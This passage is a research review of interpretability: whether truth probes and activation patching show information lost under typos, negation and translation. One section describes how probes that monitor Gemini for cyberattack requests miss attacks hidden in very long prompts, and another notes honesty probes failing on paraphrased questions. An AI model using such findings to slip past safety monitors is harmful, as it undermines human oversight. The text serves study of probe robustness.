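*Does Localization Inform Editing?* suggests that where causal tracing locates information is a separate question from which layer to edit. Tracing locates the information in hidden states during one run, but an edit to an earlier or later layer can override it. The link was closest when the edit trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's embeddings, the same input causal tracing uses. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation in editing success.

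Labiosa and colleagues found a sharper conflict when they tried to make models resist typos by training small additions to the weights of a few neighbouring layers at a time. On maths problems, the early layers that patching had pointed to were among the worst places for these additions. The deepest layers were the safest, although the gains over the unmodified model were small. Additions in early layers changed the hidden states of clean prompts in every later layer, which disrupted processing that had worked before. The harm was much weaker on a multiple-choice test, possibly because its short answers give errors less time to build up.

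This conflict makes sense because a patch inserts the exact clean state for one prompt, which isn't available when a user makes a real typo. A permanent weight change has to work for every prompt, including those with no errors.

### Does the model use what a probe can read?

Unlike a probe's accuracy, a successful patch with the right controls is evidence that later layers use something in the copied state. Patching can also detect information that other methods miss. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it revealed the influence of a user's wrong opinion roughly five layers earlier than the logit lens did.

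A hidden state encodes many concepts, so even if a patch at layer 20 changes the answer, that doesn't show that the model uses the label a probe reads there. Researchers can test the label more directly by choosing prompts that differ only in that concept, or by patching only the part of the state that lies along the probe's direction. If neither patch changes the answer, the model may encode the label without using it, or another part of the model may be compensating for the patch.

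Patching could also test whether noise makes a model process concepts in deeper layers. With the swan and goose prompts, the experimenter would find the layer at which restoring the activations at the animal's position no longer recovers the original answer, because the information has moved to other positions. Adding a meaningless prefix to both prompts should make that layer deeper if noise delays processing, but leave it unchanged if noise only weakens the signal.

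*Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) made a similar comparison in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, with irrelevant context placed before a question. The same parts of the model carried the question's subject to the answer with and without the added context, which is evidence against a delay. But the study compared whole maps of patching effects, in which a shift of one or two layers would be easy to miss, and it corrupted the subject with Gaussian noise. Repeating the experiment with swapped subjects and the "aaa" prefix would test the original claim more directly.

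## When a probe fails on altered text, has the model lost the information?

When a probe fails on altered text, the model often still has the information. An alteration can change the direction in which the hidden states encode a label, so a probe trained on clean text fails while a new one trained on altered text works. If the new probe also fails, the label may still be readable at another layer or position. The main study of truth probes on altered text concludes that models' knowledge is brittle, but it tested only a few layers, and in its largest model the probes degraded much faster than the model's own answers.

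### What it means to lose information

In the strictest sense, the model loses no information about the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformer language models give different prompts different hidden states, and found no exceptions in billions of tests on six models. They also built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from the hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) adds that the hard part is computing the prompt efficiently.

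A powerful enough probe could reconstruct a misspelt statement and classify it as true or false, even if the model did neither. Researchers who call information lost usually mean that a simple classifier can no longer extract it. An alteration can also destroy the evidence, for instance when typos make a city's name unrecognisable.

Comparing both kinds of probe with the model's own answers helps to separate the possible explanations:

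| Clean-trained probe | Retrained probe | Model's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | Right | The label is still there, in another direction |
| Fails | Works | Wrong | The label is readable, but the model doesn't use it well |
| Fails | Fails | Right | The label is readable elsewhere, or only by a more complex probe |
| Fails | Fails | Wrong | The model may no longer work out the label |

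In the typo tests by David and colleagues, the model retained most of the information, since retraining their malicious-prompt detector recovered most of its lost performance.

### Truth probes trained on altered statements

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. One of their four datasets, True-False, has simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. For the other three (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA), they joined each question to one of its possible answers. They altered the text in five ways:

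- **Typos:** one to five character edits at random places.
- **Punctuation noise:** a stray mark every 5 to 25 characters.
- **Inverted word order:** for example, "In France the city of Paris is".
- **Negation:** this also reverses the correct label.
- **Translation:** a machine translation model put the text into French or Spanish.

They trained new probes on each altered version to test the model's representations rather than how well an old probe transfers. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network, and both read the last token of the statement. A third score, P(True), came from showing the model six worked examples and then asking it whether the statement was correct. It is the probability of "correct" divided by the combined probability of "correct" and "incorrect".

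To measure how unfamiliar each version was, Haller and colleagues used perplexity, which is the exponential of the NLL:

$$\text{PPL} = e^{\text{NLL}}$$

They checked perplexity as a measure using OLMo, whose training data is public. Across the versions of True-False, perplexity tended to be higher when the text's short word sequences were rarer in the training data (the correlation between perplexity and frequency was −0.69).

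For each model and dataset, they then fitted a straight line to the AUC of each version against its average perplexity. A steeper negative slope means that truth becomes harder to read more quickly as the text becomes less familiar. On the original True-False statements, all three scores for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. These are some of the slopes for that dataset:

| Model | Linear probe | Neural network probe | Model's own answers |
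|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −0.84 | −1.37 | −0.54 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

The values come from the paper's appendix. Its main text swaps the two probe slopes for Llama 3.1 8B, giving −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the network. The difference is well within the standard errors of 0.07 to 0.08, so the swap doesn't affect the conclusions.

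### Slopes that are hard to compare

The paper calls these slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope in a regression with one predictor equals the correlation, so it can't be below −1. The table includes −1.53, and the steepest slope in the paper is −5.30. The values would make more sense as percentage points of AUC per unit of perplexity, although the paper doesn't specify this.

If so, slopes from different models aren't comparable. Suppose noise lowers the AUC from 0.95 to 0.65 in two models, while perplexity rises from 20 to 50 in one and from 40 to 340 in the other. The slopes are −1.0 and −0.1 percentage points of AUC per unit of perplexity, even though AUC fell by the same amount in both models. Larger models usually predict text better, so Llama 3.1 70B may look brittle partly because its perplexities cover a narrower range.

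Gemma-3 4B's flat slopes don't necessarily mean that the model is robust. A probe that barely works on clean text has little accuracy to lose, which is why Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes. For Gemma-3 4B, the linear probe's slope and standard error are both 0.00 on all four datasets, which suggests that the probe never worked. With the neural network probe, both Gemma models have slightly positive slopes on MMLU, with large standard errors. The claim that truth becomes harder to read in every model and dataset is therefore too strong.

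The paper also gives two MMLU slopes for the same probe on Llama 3.1 8B, −1.76 in the comparison of datasets and −0.53 in a later comparison with questions that the model answers correctly. The likely reason, found in the appendix, is that the first comparison used only 11 topics, while the later topic analyses used all 57. The 11 include three school history topics with very long passages and slopes of −1.80 to −2.04.

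But the choice of topics probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The average of the individual topic slopes differs much less, at −1.06 for the 11 topics and −0.79 for all 57. The slope for the model's own answers also shrinks from −1.95 to −0.59, the same factor of about 3.3. Both scores use the same perplexities, so a difference in how far perplexity rose in the two samples could explain the shared factor. MMLU has the steepest slope of the four datasets at −1.76, but at −0.53 it would be less steep than OpenBookQA at −0.77.

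### Is the knowledge brittle?

The best evidence for brittle knowledge is that Llama 3.1 8B's own answers got worse faster than the probes' predictions did. If typos or unusual word order had only moved the information about truth to where the probes didn't detect it, the model should still have answered well.

Llama 3.1 70B shows the opposite pattern, with its own answers degrading more slowly than its probes. The answers had a slope of −0.37, compared with −0.98 for the linear probe and −1.53 for the network. These slopes are comparable because they use the same model, statements and perplexities. Its answers also degraded more slowly than its probes on the other three datasets. The model that looks most brittle when judged by its probes therefore still had usable information about truth that the probes missed.

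The choice of layers may be one reason a probe fails on altered text. For most models, Haller and colleagues tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, plus the eighth-from-last and last layers. They picked the layer where the probe did best on the original text and used it for every altered version. In a 32-layer model, the tested layers are all in the upper half. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so they tested none between 35% and about 90% of its depth. If an alteration changed which layer a probe could read best, their results wouldn't show it.

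A small delay is still an unlikely explanation for the drop in Llama 3.1 8B, at least on simple statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of that model, and their probes were almost perfect from layer 4 on short statements about cities. Noise would have to delay such facts by a dozen layers to affect a probe at layer 16, so the drop looks more like weakening. For harder questions, probes start to work at later layers, so a smaller delay could matter.

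The token position at which the probes are applied may also make them look worse. A typo most affects the next ten or so tokens, and a True-False statement may be hardly longer than that. Inverting the word order also changes which word comes last. The P(True) prompt has more text after the statement, so the model answers from a position further from the altered words. Applying the probes after that same added text would show whether position explains the 70B result.

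The neural network probe degraded faster than the linear probe in the 70B model, even though it can represent almost any boundary that a linear probe can. The extra degradation probably comes from poor training on the model's 8,192-dimensional hidden states rather than from missing information.

Haller and colleagues also restricted the test to MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. The AUC was higher on these questions, but it fell about as quickly as on the full set. A correct answer to the original question therefore doesn't guarantee a robust representation. The model answered only the original versions, so the results don't establish whether the probes fail on altered questions that the model still gets right.

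Translation is an exception to the link with perplexity, because it lowered the AUC sharply but hardly changed perplexity. Unfamiliar text therefore can't be the whole explanation. The model may have learned fewer of the facts in French and Spanish, or the translation system may have changed some meanings. *Truth is Universal* (2024) found that the same two-dimensional structure for truth also fits German statements, so a change of language doesn't necessarily disrupt how a model represents truth.

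### Why truth probes fail on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes trained on ordinary statements fail on negated ones. In later tests on Llama 3.1 8B, however, negation had no effect on the AUC of retrained probes. Haller and colleagues conclude that the problem was the trained probe rather than the model's representation.

*Truth is Universal* explains how such a probe can fail. One direction in the hidden states separates true from false statements in general, while another does so with the opposite sign when the statement contains a negation. Here is a simplified example with one number for each direction:

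| Statement | Correct label | General direction | Direction that flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | False | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | True | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | False | −1 | 1 |

A probe trained on the first two statements can use either direction or both. If it uses only the one that flips, it gets every negated statement wrong and its AUC is 0. If it adds the two numbers, both negated statements score 0 and the AUC is 0.5. Neither result means that the hidden states lack information about which statements are true. An AUC near 0 is strong evidence that they contain related information, because a probe with no information would score about 0.5.

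Poulis and colleagues found this reversal in Llama 3.1 8B. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on ordinary city statements had an AUC close to 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both ordinary and negated statements. At layer 7, the direction that flips under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with 10% for the general direction. Each explained about 33% at layer 12, and the general direction explained more than the other after that.

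*Truth is Universal* also analysed layer 12, so the two directions it reports may describe a transition between layers rather than a fixed property of the model. The choice of layer could help explain why studies disagree about negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and suggests that success depends more on the model than on the probe. But it uses only one layer per model (layer 12 or 13 in the smaller models) and counts any AUC above 0.5 as success.

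The reversal also exposes a weakness in the retrained test. Early layers seem to encode whether Paris goes with France, without accounting for "not". If every training statement is negated, a new probe can use this match, reverse its answer, and score perfectly even if the model doesn't encode the negation. Unchanged AUC on negated statements therefore doesn't show that the model encodes whether they are true.

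The model's own answers suggest it sometimes hasn't lost the information when a probe fails. In Haller and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, negation clearly lowered the AUC of P(True) but affected neither probe. Training one probe on a mix of ordinary and negated statements would be a better test, because reversing the answer would then fail on half of the statements.

### Harder statements and added instructions

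No direct reply to Haller and colleagues seems to exist. Poulis and colleagues come closest. They cite Haller's study and agree that truth probes are more fragile than earlier work suggested, but they changed the difficulty of the statements instead of damaging the text. In their simplest task, a statement places one city in a country. In a harder task, a statement might say that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. Judging either statement takes the same kind of geographical knowledge, but the second also requires counting.

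In Llama 3.1 8B, probes detect the simple facts in early to middle layers, but counting and arithmetic only in later ones. This supports the idea that harder concepts appear in deeper layers, because the two city tasks draw on the same facts. But the harder statements are also longer, so difficulty isn't the only thing that changes.

A probe again failed to transfer even though the model had a readable signal. At layer 25, a probe trained on statements that count two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on the harder statements that count five. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, using a different direction in the model's representations.

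Even a helpful instruction can have this effect, with no noise in the text. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the directions found without the instruction. Probes trained without the instruction lost accuracy sharply at some layers when tested with it.

Small changes of wording can be just as damaging. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained an "honesty direction" on the original TruthfulQA questions, in models fine-tuned on wrong answers. The direction's AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original wording but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. Replacing words lowered the AUC about as much as translating a question into another language and back. These figures are only for the direction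 trained on the original wording, so one trained on paraphrases might still work.

### Probes under shifts in real use

A deployed probe encounters changes that its developers didn't choose. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the probes read one layer near the middle of the model. The main difficulty was length, because the researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts but tested them on long ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code, and the researchers hid attacks in similar prompts.

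| How the probe combines tokens | Long prompts in training | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | No | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | No | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average (attention) | Yes | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | No | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

A plain average of the probe's token scores fails on long prompts because the other tokens dilute the attack. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and all other tokens score −0.1. In a 500-token prompt, the average is 1.92. With 900,000 other tokens, it is about −0.1, although the harmful tokens still score 10.

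Training on long prompts fixed the weighted average but took 22 times the resources. Taking the highest average over any ten tokens worked almost as well without long training prompts. The hidden states therefore still contained the evidence of an attack, and the probe failed because of how it combined them. Kramár and colleagues warn that many of their results have wide error bars, so small differences between probes mean little.

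Some failures remained even when training covered the same kind of input. The probes were trained on conversations that start harmlessly and become malicious over several turns, but the ten-token probe still missed 26% of such attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash itself missed only 14% when asked to judge the conversations, which suggests that the probe missed information the model could use. However, Gemini also flagged more harmless conversations, 20% compared with the probe's 11%, so part of its advantage may come from flagging conversations more readily.

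Changing the source of the text can hurt a probe's performance more than typos do. When David and colleagues tested their attack-detection probes on unaltered text from datasets left out of training, the AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe. In their original test, a few typos lowered the AUC only from 0.998 to 0.993, although the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-alarm rate fell much further. A study of noise should therefore also test probes on unaltered text from a new source, to show how much of the drop in performance is specific to noise.

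### What should a researcher report?

A study that claims a perturbation has removed information should report at least these results:

1. **Three probes on the same held-out prompts:** one trained on clean text, one on altered text and one on a mixture. The mixed probe shows whether a single direction works for both.
2. **Every layer:** choosing the best layer on clean text hides any change in depth.
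3. **Several positions:** these should include the last token, an average over the prompt and a token after a short fixed ending, where the direct effect of a typo has faded.
4. **The model's own answers to the altered prompts:** people should judge a sample of the same prompts, to check that the alteration left enough information to answer.
5. **AUC and accuracy before and after the change:** a slope alone hides both a poor starting point and differences in perplexity between models.

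If the retrained probe works but the model answers incorrectly, activation patching can test whether the model uses the information. The other checks need few extra runs because one pass over each prompt produces the hidden states for every layer and position.
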